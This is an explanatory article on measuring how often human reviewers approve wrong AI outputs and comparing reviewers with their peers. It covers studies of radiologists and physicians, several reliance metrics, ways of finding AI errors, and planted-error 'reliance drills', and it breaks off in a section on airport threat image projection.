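# Peer-comparison feedback as a way to detect and correct overreliance on AI

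## What overreliance is, and what comparing overseers would involve

Peer-comparison feedback on AI reliance is a proposed way of improving human review of AI systems. An organisation measures how often each reviewer approves wrong AI outputs, compares that rate with the rates of colleagues who do similar work, and sends the reviewer the comparison. The hope is that reviewers will check more carefully if they learn that they let through more errors than their colleagues. The idea comes from medicine, where hospitals and health authorities have long sent doctors figures on their own practice.

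Overseers are people who review an AI system's outputs and can accept, change or reject them. Examples include a radiologist who reads a scan alongside an AI's suggestion and an insurance clerk who signs off decisions that an AI has drafted. Organisations count on overseers to stop the AI's mistakes, which they cannot do if they approve whatever the AI produces.

### Overreliance, under-reliance and automation bias

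Overreliance means accepting AI outputs that are wrong and that the overseer could have caught. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, mention lawyers who filed a court brief with six citations to cases that a chatbot had invented. Looking up any one of the six would have exposed the problem. Under-reliance means rejecting or ignoring outputs that are right, and it also does harm. If a doctor dismisses a correct AI diagnosis, the patient may die. Any measure has to account for both, because an overseer who rejects everything never accepts a wrong output but is useless.

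Both terms describe people's behaviour, not their feelings about the AI. Ibrahim and colleagues distinguish overreliance from trust because people also rely on a system to save time or reduce their workload. A survey of overseers' trust in the AI would miss reliance of this kind. Automation bias, the tendency to favour an automated suggestion over contrary evidence, is only one cause of overreliance. For example, a reviewer with ninety seconds per case may approve wrong outputs for lack of time rather than because of bias.

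Researchers disagree about where overreliance begins. The usual definition is adopting an AI output that is wrong. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) instead defines it as following AI advice on a problem that the person would have solved better alone. Suppose a radiologist accepts an AI's misreading of a scan, but would have made the same mistake unaided. This is overreliance under the usual definition but not under the paper's, because the AI made nothing worse. If a doctor sends a patient an AI-drafted reply that is accurate but much less helpful than the one she would have written herself, only the paper's definition counts it as overreliance. That definition also depends on what the organisation means by "better". Where speed matters, a quick answer with a small flaw can be preferable to a slow and perfect one, and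 a manager has to decide how large a flaw to accept in exchange for speed.

Hunter's definition is closer to what an organisation presumably cares about, which is whether the AI made the decision worse. It is also much harder to apply, because nobody observes what an overseer would have done alone on a live case. A workable compromise is to count the wrong outputs that overseers accept but a competent person could have caught. Hunter and colleagues approach this by planting mistakes that the overseer ought to recognise.

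### How readily people accept wrong outputs

The best-known figures come from breast screening. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a category that the radiologists believed an AI had suggested. The categories came from BI-RADS, the standard scale doctors use to describe findings in breast images and help decide what to do next. The suggestions were all correct for the first ten mammograms, but the researchers supplied wrong ones for 12 of the other 40.

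| Readers | Number | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced readers had more than 15 years of practice on average, according to the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). They still got fewer than half of the cases right when the AI's suggestion was wrong.

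The table compares cases where the AI's suggestion was right with cases where it was wrong. It does not compare reading with and without AI, so we cannot blame the AI for the whole drop, because right suggestions probably raised the higher figures, just as wrong ones reduced the lower figures. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, adds that the AI was simulated, that 12 errors in 40 is far more than systems in clinical use make, and that no patient's care depended on the answers. The experiment therefore shows that wrong suggestions can mislead radiologists, but not how often they do so in a clinic.

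Two smaller studies do include unaided readings. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking experiment in which ten British breast-screening readers interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. On the cases that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the AI. The AI's error in these cases was to give no warning, which an overseer can accept without noticing. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers looked for bulging arteries in brain scans, and the AI raised false alarms. Inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 readings as unremarkable without the AI and only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers rated 19 of 30 as unremarkable either way. Experience gave full protection against false alarms in this study but only partial protection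 in Dratsch's, and both studies had too few readers in each group to settle the matter.

Training is the obvious remedy for overreliance, and one trial studied physicians who had already been trained. For *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on what chatbots can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their answers critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. The researchers randomly assigned 22 physicians to receive unaltered recommendations from ChatGPT-4o and 22 to receive recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Consulting the chatbot was optional, and about 70% of participants did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

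Reviewers who did not know each physician's group scored the quality of the reasoning. Scores averaged 84.9% with error-free advice and 73.3% with flawed advice, a gap of 14.0 percentage points after statistical adjustment (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice. Because every participant had taken the course, the trial cannot show whether the course helped. It does show that flawed advice from the chatbot led trained physicians to make more errors, even though they were free to ignore it.

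Dratsch and Qazi both planted errors at a much higher rate than overseers would meet in ordinary work with a good system. But better AI does not necessarily make the overseer's job easier. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that as systems improve, their remaining errors become more convincing and harder to detect. They also concede that the known harms from overreliance on chatbots are often isolated cases, which they attribute partly to the lack of valid ways to measure overreliance.

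### Why organisations want a measure

Some of the motives are commercial. Hunter and colleagues point out that insurers tend to charge less to organisations with strong risk management, and that before business partners accept the use of an AI, they may want evidence that people are catching its mistakes.

There is also a legal motive. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively, and it specifically mentions automation bias. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must enable overseers to stay aware that they may tend to follow the system's output automatically or too readily. This duty does not apply yet, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it. For the stand-alone uses listed in Annex III of the Act, the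 start date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026). For AI inside regulated products, which include most AI-enabled medical devices, Sánchez gives the new date as 2 August 2028.

Article 14 calls for awareness of overreliance but does not require anyone to measure it or to compare overseers. The duty falls on the provider, while the overseers usually work for the organisation that deploys the system. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that this focus on providers does too little about design and working context as causes of the bias, and that a duty of awareness is hard to enforce. An organisation that knew what share of wrong outputs its overseers accept could at least give a regulator a figure to check.

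Sánchez makes a similar case for measurement in hospitals, where a clinician can satisfy a rule about human oversight by signing off on an AI recommendation without reading it. He proposes studying how often clinicians override the AI, but warns against judging anyone on that rate alone. A clinician who almost never overrides the AI may be inattentive, or may have an accurate AI and easy cases.

### Why colleagues' figures might change behaviour

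Audit and feedback means measuring a professional's practice over a period and telling them the result. A family doctor might receive a quarterly letter showing the share of her cough and cold patients she prescribed antibiotics to. Peer comparison adds the same figure for other doctors in the area.

The colleagues' figure would give an overseer new information. Someone who approves a wrong output often never hears about it, so she has little evidence of how well she checks. Even if she learns that she accepted 40% of the wrong outputs she saw, she cannot tell whether that is bad, because the errors may have been nearly impossible to spot. If colleagues doing the same kind of work accepted only 15% of theirs, most of the errors were probably catchable.

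The comparison also shows overseers what is normal. An overseer who assumed that everyone signs off quickly may learn that they don't. Reputation matters too, because people dislike looking careless to colleagues or managers. In RSNA's release, Dratsch suggested that making users feel accountable for their own decisions can help reduce automation bias, and giving each overseer a personal figure is one way to do that.

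The best way to deliver the feedback depends on which of these changes the overseer's behaviour. If it is information, a private and accurate report should be enough. If it is reputation, the figure will have more effect when a manager can see it, but the overseer will also have more reason to improve the figure without improving the checking. Norms can also mislead. In Dratsch's experiment, the average inexperienced reader got about four in five of the cases with wrong suggestions wrong, and would have looked normal in a comparison with equally inexperienced colleagues.

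### The scheme, step by step

Imagine an insurer with thirty claims handlers who review decisions drafted by an AI. Over three months, one handler reviews 600 drafts. The insurer identifies 25 of them as wrong, some because a specialist re-examined a sample and others because the insurer planted the errors itself. The handler accepted 15 of the 25, so her overreliance rate is 60%. The insurer also calculates the share of correct drafts she rejected, because a handler could get an overreliance rate of zero by rejecting every draft. Her acceptance rate across all 600 drafts would be far easier to collect, but it doesn't distinguish between accepting correct drafts and accepting wrong ones.

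The insurer then compares her 60% with the figure for handlers who receive similar claims, say 40%. The claims have to be similar because a handler who gets the most complicated files will miss more errors through no fault of her own.

Then someone has to decide whether to flag her figure as needing attention. With only 25 wrong drafts, luck can produce large gaps between overseers. Dratsch's readers each faced 12 wrong suggestions. If every inexperienced reader had had the same 19.8% chance of getting each case right, luck alone could have given their scores a standard deviation of about 11.5 percentage points. The actual standard deviation was 14.0. Most of the difference among those readers may therefore have been due to chance, and ranking them would have meant little.

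If the insurer flags the handler, it sends her both figures, preferably with some of the drafts she should have stopped. Hunter and colleagues describe a similar process that doesn't compare overseers with their peers. They would start with a simple warning and move to a course on checklists and guided reflection for people who keep missing errors. If many overseers fail, they would instead have the organisation add fail-safes to the decision or, at the extreme, take the AI out of the workplace.

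Three months later the insurer measures again to see whether she accepts fewer wrong drafts without rejecting more right ones. Even if she does, that would be weak evidence that the message worked, because a handler picked out after an unusually bad quarter will tend to do better in the next one anyway.

### The missing trial

No published trial appears to have used peer comparison to address reliance on AI. Hunter and colleagues outline an experiment with about 150 medical students. Some would learn whether they had caught planted errors, but none would see how the others had done.

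The nearest completed trial is *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026). In it, 72 physicians trained in AI worked through six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and in three cases the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on standard tests and, for each case, an accuracy rating and a traffic-light colour that the researchers derived from three other language models. Physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is encouraging about feedback in general, but the cues showed physicians which recommendation to doubt as they read it, whereas a peer figure arrives weeks later and concerns the overseer's own record.

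The case for comparing overseers rests on evidence from other fields, mainly randomized trials in which doctors received figures about their prescribing. Those doctors faced a different task from an AI overseer's. A doctor can cut her antibiotic prescriptions by deciding to write fewer, but an overseer who decides to accept fewer wrong outputs still has to work out which ones are wrong.

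## Choosing a measure of reliance

Measures of reliance differ mainly in the data they need. Some need only what review software usually records, which is what each overseer accepted and how long she took. Others also require someone to establish which outputs were wrong, and the most detailed ones need the answer the overseer gave before she saw the AI's.

A cheap measure can make a good overseer look bad. Suppose an AI produces 400 outputs a month for each overseer, and 20 of them are wrong. Three overseers handle their outputs as follows:

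| Overseer | Wrong outputs accepted (of 20) | Right outputs accepted (of 380) | Acceptance rate | Overreliance rate | Under-reliance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 376 | 97% | 60% | 1% |
| B | 8 | 380 | 97% | 40% | 0% |
| Typical peer | 8 | 360 | 92% | 40% | 5% |

B is the best of the three. She catches as many errors as the typical peer without rejecting any correct outputs, and she beats A on both counts.

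### Acceptance rate

*Acceptance rate = outputs accepted ÷ all outputs reviewed*

A and B score the same on this measure, and both look more deferential than the typical peer. An organisation that flagged high acceptance rates would therefore warn its best overseer.

The problem with using acceptance rate is that right outputs vastly outnumber wrong ones. If B stopped catching errors, her rate would rise by only three points, to 100%. If she began rejecting one right output in ten, it would fall by nine and a half points. An overseer who never made a mistake would accept exactly 95%. The typical peer accepted 92% because they rejected 20 right outputs, which is not a sign of extra care.

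An organisation that knows how often the AI errs can still learn something from acceptance rates. Only 380 of the 400 outputs were right, so anyone who accepted 388 must have accepted at least 8 wrong ones. An acceptance rate of 97% could therefore mean an overreliance rate anywhere from 40% to 100%, while a rate of 92% could mean anything from zero to 100%. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) has a smaller example, with ten yes-or-no decisions and an AI that gets seven right. Someone who accepts seven of the ten recommendations could finish with all ten decisions correct or only four, depending on which seven they accept.

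Data from clinicians show the same problem. Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026) analysed four studies in *Under what influence*. By their count, 330 clinicians made about 15,000 diagnostic decisions in these studies. The clinicians answered alone, saw the AI's suggestion, and then gave a final answer.

| Study | Final answers that matched the AI's | Matching answers that were wrong | Answers changed after seeing the AI's |
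|---|---|---|---|
| Endoscopy | 81% | 11% | 8% |
| Heart tracings (ECG) | 79% | 27% | 10% |
| Spine X-rays | 72% | 4% | 24% |
| Knee MRI | 71% | 9% | 6% |

Agreement was almost the same for endoscopy and heart tracings, but clinicians who agreed with the AI were wrong more than twice as often on the tracings. In the MRI study, much of the agreement existed before the radiologists saw any advice. They were right 79% of the time on their own, and the AI was right 80% of the time. Two readers that accurate would agree on about 67% of yes-or-no questions even if their errors were unrelated. The main failing in that study was under-reliance. Radiologists whose first answer was wrong usually kept it when the AI was right.

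Campagner and colleagues also calculate a single score for appropriate reliance, which ranged from 28% for MRI to 52% for heart tracings. The scores are low partly because, when a clinician and the AI are both right from the start, the case counts as appropriate only if the clinician becomes more confident after seeing the advice. A radiologist who was already certain of the right answer gets no credit when the AI agrees, so the 28% doesn't mean that the radiologists mishandled the other 72% of cases.

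### Review time and self-reports

*Review time = time of the decision − time the output appeared*

An organisation could compare each overseer's median review time with her colleagues'. Extremely short times are informative, since nobody can check a ten-page draft in four seconds. Otherwise, review time is hard to interpret, because an expert may spot an error at a glance and a slow reviewer may have a hard case or have been interrupted.

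There is some evidence that slowing people down helps. In experiments for *Adjust for Trust* (2026), Srinivasan and Thomason had people answer questions with AI advice and report their trust in the AI after each one. Forcing users to pause when their trust was high reduced overreliance, but pauses did not reduce under-reliance. Because the pauses were forced, this doesn't show that people who choose to work slowly catch more errors. Srinivasan and Thomason also tried to infer users' trust from features of their interactions with the AI, but couldn't do so accurately.

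Asking overseers how much they rely on the AI is a poor substitute for observing what they do. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's self-reported reliance had a correlation of 0.425 with their tendency to follow the AI's recommendations, so it accounted for only about 18% of the variation in that tendency.

### Switch rate

*Switch rate = first answers changed to the AI's answer ÷ first answers that differed from the AI's*

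Measuring the switch rate requires overseers to commit to an answer before they see the AI's, but nobody has to establish who was right. It improves on the acceptance rate by leaving out cases where the overseer agreed with the AI all along. However, it counts a switch from a right answer to a wrong one the same as a switch from wrong to right, and an overseer should switch often if the AI is much better than she is at the task.

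Srinivasan and Thomason therefore also split the disagreements by whether the AI was right. Doctors making diagnoses accepted 26% of the AI's misdiagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise. An overseer's figures may therefore depend partly on how well the AI has recently performed for her, which is a reason to compare people over the same period.

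### Overreliance and under-reliance rates

*Overreliance rate = wrong outputs accepted ÷ all wrong outputs reviewed*

*Under-reliance rate = right outputs rejected ÷ all right outputs reviewed*

These rates do distinguish A, with 60% overreliance, from B, with 40%. But to calculate them, the organisation has to find out which outputs were wrong, which is usually the expensive part of a scheme.

The two rates have to be read together because A could match B's overreliance rate by rejecting a random third of the outputs she now accepts. That would stop four more errors but also reject about 125 correct outputs.

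Combining overreliance and underreliance into one score can also mislead. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment on ways of presenting AI advice, found that adding explanations raised appropriate reliance, the combined score, by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But when the advice was wrong, people overrode it 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference that chance could easily explain. An organisation that looked only at the combined score might have concluded that explanations helped people catch errors.

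Any combined score also assumes how harmful a missed error is compared with a needless rejection. Suppose the outputs are yes-or-no decisions, so that rejecting a wrong output gives the right answer and rejecting a right one gives the wrong answer. The AI alone would be correct 95% of the time, and the final decisions are correct 96% of the time with A, 98% with B and 93% with the typical peer. By simple accuracy, the typical peer is worse than no overseer, because she stops 12 errors and introduces 20, but that judgement changes if missed errors are harmful enough. She catches four more errors than A and rejects 16 more right outputs, so she is a better overseer than A only if a missed error does more than four times as much harm as a needless rejection. Managers should settle that ratio before they decide what counts as a good score.

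The overreliance rate also has limitations. It counts a misspelt name and a wrong drug dose equally unless the organisation weights errors by severity. It includes errors that nobody could have caught, so a rate of zero may be impossible. It also doesn't show why the overseer accepted a wrong output. The AI may have swayed her, or she may already have believed the same wrong thing.

### Measures that use the overseer's first answer

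To tell those two explanations apart, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, record a first answer and ignore every case in which it matches the AI's. They then calculate two figures from the disagreements:

*Relative AI reliance = switches from a wrong first answer to the AI's right one ÷ all cases where the first answer was wrong and the AI was right*

*Relative self-reliance = right first answers kept against wrong AI advice ÷ all cases where the first answer was right and the AI was wrong*

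Both measures run from 0 to 1, and higher is better. The researchers tested them on 200 online participants, who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Each participant saw 16 reviews, chosen so that the AI was wrong on half. One group saw only the AI's verdict, and the other also saw highlighting on the words that had influenced it.

With the AI's verdict alone, relative self-reliance was 72% and relative AI reliance was 30%. This means that when participants disagreed with the AI, they kept their own answer 72% of the time if the AI was wrong and 70% of the time if it was right. Because these rates are so close, the 72% looks more like stubbornness, though Schemmer and colleagues take it as a sign that participants could recognise wrong advice. Highlighting raised relative AI reliance to 39%, with relative self-reliance at 69%, a modest sign that participants became better at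 telling right advice from wrong.

The two figures can also move in opposite directions. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that people who saw explanations with examples followed good advice more often (higher relative AI reliance) than people who saw explanations based on features of the case. But they resisted bad advice less often (lower relative self-reliance) than people who saw no explanation.

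For comparing people, these measures have a less obvious flaw. Suppose A and B had recorded yes-or-no first answers on all 400 cases:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| First answer right, AI wrong | 10 cases, kept her answer in 8 | 16 cases, kept her answer in 12 |
| First answer wrong, AI right | 40 cases, switched in 36 | 20 cases, switched in 20 |
| Relative self-reliance | 80% | 75% |
| Relative AI reliance | 90% | 100% |
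| Switch rate | 76% | 67% |

A now scores better than B on relative self-reliance, although B catches 12 errors and A catches only 8. The measure leaves out the ten wrong outputs on which A had made the same mistake herself. An overseer who knows little can score well on it by keeping the few right answers she has. Hunter and colleagues' definition of overreliance gives a similar result, because it also leaves out errors the overseer would have made anyway. Only 2 of A's 12 accepted errors would count as overreliance, compared with 4 of B's 8.

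First answers are still useful for working out what kind of help someone needs. A would have made most of her accepted errors even without the AI, so she probably needs training in the subject. Half of B's accepted errors came from abandoning a right answer, so she might need more confidence in her own judgement.

First answers are hard to collect, though. Schoeffer and colleagues note that in many real settings people never make an independent decision before the AI is involved, and that those who do may stick to their first decision when they make the final one. An overseer who must answer every case herself also loses much of the time the AI was meant to save. A reasonable compromise would be to ask for first answers on a random sample of cases.

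### Relying too much, or on the wrong cases

In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) object to judging reliance by whether the AI turned out to be right. If the person and the AI were equally likely to be right about a case, following the AI was reasonable even when it led to an error. They define the reliance level as the probability that a person follows the AI when the two disagree, and they compare each person with an ideal decision-maker who sees the case and both answers and always picks the answer with the better expected result.

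The method needs four scores:

- R is the ideal decision-maker's score.
- R₀ is the score from always following the AI or always following the person's first answers, whichever is higher.
- Rₘ is the score of an ideal decision-maker who must follow the AI exactly as often as the real person does, but can choose the cases.
- S is the person's actual score.

*Reliance loss = (R − Rₘ) ÷ (R − R₀)*

*Discrimination loss = (Rₘ − S) ÷ (R − R₀)*

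Reliance loss is the performance lost by following the AI too often or too seldom, while discrimination loss is the performance lost by following it in the wrong cases.

If we score A's first answers by the number of correct decisions, she gets 384, while always following the AI gets 380. Guo and colleagues' main analyses use a generous ideal, which in this example picks the right answer whenever either A or the AI has it, and so gets 390. The ideal follows the AI in 40 of the 50 disagreements, while A follows it in 38. An ideal decision-maker who could follow the AI in only 38 disagreements would get 388 right. A therefore loses two correct decisions by following the AI too seldom and four by choosing the wrong cases. As shares of the 10-decision gap between the ideal and always following the AI, her reliance loss is 20% and her discrimination loss is 40%.

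By this definition, A, who accepts 60% of wrong outputs, relies on the AI slightly too little. B relies on it too much, in 24 disagreements when the ideal is 20, but has no discrimination loss. Unlike the overreliance rate, the framework measures how well someone chooses between her own answer and the AI's, and it excludes errors that both of them made.

What an organisation should tell its overseers depends on whether they follow the AI too often or follow it on the wrong questions. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which online participants answered law-school admission questions with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Bansal's team suspected that explanations had made people rely on the AI too much. Participants did follow it more often than the ideal, but this reduced their performance very little. Most of the reduction came from following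 it on the wrong questions. Telling such people to accept fewer outputs would hardly help, because they need to learn which outputs to doubt.

Collecting first answers may also change the behaviour that an organisation is trying to measure. Guo and colleagues examined another experiment, in which people predicted whether defendants would be re-arrested. Participants who made their own prediction before seeing the AI's had a lower reliance loss but a slightly higher discrimination loss than those who saw the AI's prediction straight away.

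The method would be difficult to apply to individual overseers. It assumes a choice between two answers, so it doesn't suit someone who edits a draft. The ideal decision-maker's performance is also hard to estimate. With few cases, the estimate can depend on hindsight that no real person could have. And if the AI is far better than the overseers, R and R₀ are nearly equal, so small differences in performance produce huge percentages. In an earlier hotel-review experiment that Guo and colleagues reanalysed, even the ideal decision-maker barely improved on the AI alone.

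### Drafts and other open-ended outputs

Many overseers edit AI text instead of accepting or rejecting it, so one option is to measure how much of the AI's text they keep. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (Welzel and Vincent, 2026) had 47 people write about a short story and compared their texts with AI suggestions for wording, structure, meaning and sentiment. People who saw a complete AI answer wrote texts that were closer to it. But the researchers had checked that the suggestions were accurate, so closeness was not a sign of error. Like the acceptance rate, similarity can be high because the AI's draft was good and needed few changes.

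A closer equivalent of the overreliance rate would be the share of known errors in a draft that remain in the final version. For under-reliance, a checker could count the correct passages that the overseer's edits made wrong.

### Which measures can support a comparison

The overreliance and under-reliance rates, reported side by side, are the best basis for comparing overseers. They rank B above both A and the typical peer, they don't require first answers, and an overseer can understand them without training in statistics. However, researchers have mostly used these measures to compare groups in one-off sessions, which offers little evidence that one professional's rate is stable from month to month. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured whether people relied on AI appropriately. Thirteen reported overreliance, only eight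 reported under-reliance, and 20 used novices. The average experiment had about 309 participants. A and B each saw only 20 wrong outputs, so luck alone could produce the gap between them.

An organisation also has to define its rates precisely before comparing them with published ones. The overreliance formula in Raees and Papangelis's review divides the number of correct first answers that the person changed to wrong ones because of the AI by the total number of initial disagreements. With that formula, A's rate is 4% and B's is 11%, which reverses their ranking.

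Acceptance rate, review time and switch rate are not good enough to compare people, but they can help identify whose work to check. If someone accepts far more outputs than the AI gets right, or approves long documents within seconds, a specialist could re-examine a sample of her cases. The organisation should review the results before sending her any comparison. Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance can then help explain a poor overreliance rate. Guo and colleagues' measures are better suited to a whole team, which provides more cases to estimate them from. If the team's loss is mostly discrimination loss, the organisation should focus on showing people what the AI's errors look like.

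## Finding out when the AI was wrong

To calculate overreliance rates, an organisation needs to know which AI outputs were wrong. It can compare outputs with what happens later, have a specialist recheck a random sample of cases, or use seeded errors, which are mistakes it deliberately puts into AI outputs.

| Source | Cost | Delay | Main bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later outcomes | Low, if the organisation already records them | Months or years | Some errors never come to light, and luck affects outcomes |
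| Second review of a random sample | High, because a specialist redoes each case | Days or weeks | The specialist may be wrong too |
| Seeded errors | Moderate, because someone has to write each error and stop it doing harm | None | Planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than real ones |

A breast-screening service learns about some of the cancers it missed when it screens the same women again years later, which is too late for a quarterly comparison. And a bad outcome doesn't prove that the decision was bad. The overseer's decision also affects whether anyone discovers a mistake. If a claims handler wrongly rejects a claim, the customer may appeal, but if she wrongly pays one, the customer will probably keep quiet.

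A second review by a specialist can find errors that nobody complains about. The specialist should work from the original documents, without seeing the AI's output or the overseer's decision, because either could sway her. This takes a lot of work. At the insurer described earlier, each of the thirty handlers reviews 600 drafts a quarter. If the AI is wrong on 5% of them, a specialist would have to recheck about 500 of one handler's drafts to find 25 errors, or about 15,000 drafts a quarter for all thirty handlers.

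The insurer could learn more from each error it finds by showing the same draft to the other 29 handlers as if it were new. This turns a real error into a seeded one, and everyone faces the same case. It takes up the handlers' time, though, and they may warn each other.

When an organisation plants errors to test whether staff catch them, the usefulness of the result depends heavily on how closely those errors resemble the AI's own. *For the record*, a review of AI tools that write clinical notes, reports that omissions can be particularly hard to spot, because the reader has to notice that something is missing. If an AI mostly errs by leaving things out, an organisation that plants only false statements will probably overestimate how often its staff catch the AI's errors.

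### Why checking only disputed cases misleads

Rechecking only the outputs that overseers rejected finds only the AI errors they caught. In the previous section's example, A caught 8 of her 20 wrong outputs and B caught 12. Rechecking their rejections would find those 8 and 12 errors but none of the ones they accepted, so both would appear to have an overreliance rate of zero. Rechecking only the cases that led to complaints would put everyone's rate close to 100%, because nobody complains about an error that the overseer stopped.

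Audits of AI systems can have the same gap. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists re-examine questions from published tests of AI. For four of the six tests, they saved effort by auditing only the 250 questions on which all of the AI's attempts had been marked wrong. An audit like this can find correct answers that were marked wrong, but it will miss any wrong answers that were accepted.

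An organisation can recheck a larger share of rejected outputs than accepted ones, as long as it samples the accepted ones at random and weights the results. The typical peer in the earlier example rejected 32 outputs, of which 12 were wrong, and accepted 368, of which 8 were wrong. If a specialist rechecks all 32 rejections and a random tenth of the acceptances, each error she finds among the acceptances counts as ten in the weighted results.

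The true overreliance rate is 40%. The specialist will find only 0.8 accepted errors on average, and about 42% of the time she will find none and report a rate of zero. If she finds one, the estimate is 45%, and if she finds two, it is 63%. Weighting removes most of the bias, but the estimate is still far too noisy to judge one person. An estimate for a team of thirty would be much less noisy.

### How a reliance drill works

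Hunter and colleagues propose planting errors in a five-step process they call a reliance drill: choose the error, assess the risk, run the drill, check for harm and correct the overreliance. Their main example is a doctor who uses an AI to draft replies to patients' emails and can edit each draft or send it unchanged.

The planted error has to be subtle enough for a careless reader to miss and serious enough to matter. In the email example, accuracy matters more than speed and doctors generally give reliable information, so any mistake that could harm the patient makes the draft worse than what the doctor would have written. The organisation would add a small but medically important mistake. When it is less clear how serious an error must be to matter, Hunter and colleagues suggest planting errors of varying severity, because missing an obvious one is stronger evidence of overreliance.

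Instructing the AI to make a mistake is quicker than editing the drafts by hand. Hunter and colleagues tried this with GPT-4o Mini and a multiple-choice question about a breathless woman with an unusual heart sound. The model usually gave the right answer, a hole between the upper chambers of the heart. When the researchers told it to mislead the user as convincingly as possible, it chose a narrowed heart valve instead and added a short, plausible explanation.

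The risk assessment is mainly about where to run the drill. An unannounced drill during normal work shows how people really behave, but someone may act on the planted error. A separate test environment is safer, though people may be more careful there. Live drills are riskiest when people work under time pressure, when decisions are open-ended or irreversible, and when there are few fail-safes. In a hospital, a manager could schedule drills away from emergencies, or doctors could be allowed to suspend them.

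Hunter and colleagues consider the risk in the email example fairly low. Most patient emails aren't urgent, and the hospital can set up the system so that doctors can't send anything during the drill. The system would have to block the email after the doctor presses "send", because a disabled button would reveal the drill.

Live drills are ruled out in nuclear command and control, where misleading an operator is always too dangerous, and for military staff who use an AI to watch for hostile activity. Both groups would have to practise in a dedicated training environment, perhaps over long sessions that imitate the strain of real watch-keeping.

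During the drill, the AI would put a mistake into roughly one email in a thousand. If a doctor tried to send the email without correcting it, the hospital would flag her as potentially overreliant.

Afterwards, investigators check whether she acted on the false information in some other way and put right any harm. They also explain the drill to her so that she doesn't start distrusting good drafts or switch to an AI tool that the hospital doesn't monitor. Hunter and colleagues would also have them watch for anxiety among staff. Finally, they correct the overreliance, starting with an immediate warning and escalating as described earlier.

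### How many tests each overseer gets

One drill per thousand emails is too few to measure an individual's overreliance. A doctor who answers 20 messages a day sees about 1,200 drafts in a quarter, including about one drill. With one drill, her overreliance rate for the quarter will be either 0% or 100%. She would need about five years to accumulate 25 drills. The insurer's claims handler, with 600 drafts a quarter, would need more than ten years.

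Real message volumes vary widely. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes a study by Tai-Seale and colleagues of 10,679 replies by 122 primary care physicians, an average of about 88 each. If every reply had begun as an AI draft, the whole group would have seen about 11 planted errors, and most physicians would have seen none.

At the other extreme, *Leveraging large language models for generating responses to patient messages* puts a primary care physician's inbox at about 150 messages a day. That would give nine drills a quarter if the AI drafted a reply to every message. But *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) found that 75 health professionals in New York used such drafts only 19.4% of the time. A doctor who ignores the draft and writes her own reply hasn't shown whether she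 would have caught the error, so at that rate only about two of the nine drills would be usable.

Flagging doctors after a single failure would also catch many of them. Biro and colleagues (2025) simulated this task by giving primary care physicians AI-drafted replies to patients, some of which contained errors. According to a summary by the medical reference service epocrates, physicians submitted 35% to 45% of the erroneous drafts unedited. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal Messages?* reports that they missed two thirds of the erroneous drafts on average. If doctors did equally badly in live drills, one drill each would flag two thirds of the staff.

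A hospital could plant errors more often. Planting an error in one in 25 drafts would give the claims handler 24 tests a quarter. But people who meet errors more often tend to look harder for them, so the measured miss rate may be lower than their miss rate in ordinary work. Checking the altered drafts also takes time that overseers could spend on real cases.

One test per thousand drafts suits a large organisation that wants to measure itself as a whole. If 500 doctors each see 1,200 drafts a quarter, the hospital gets 600 tests, enough to notice a change in the overall rate.

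### Fictional threats in airport X-rays

Airports have planted errors on a large scale for years. Real bombs and guns almost never turn up in hand luggage, so many airports use threat image projection, in which software adds a stored X-ray image of a weapon to the image of a real bag. A screener's hit rate is the share of these planted threats she detects, which is equivalent to 100% minus an overreliance rate.

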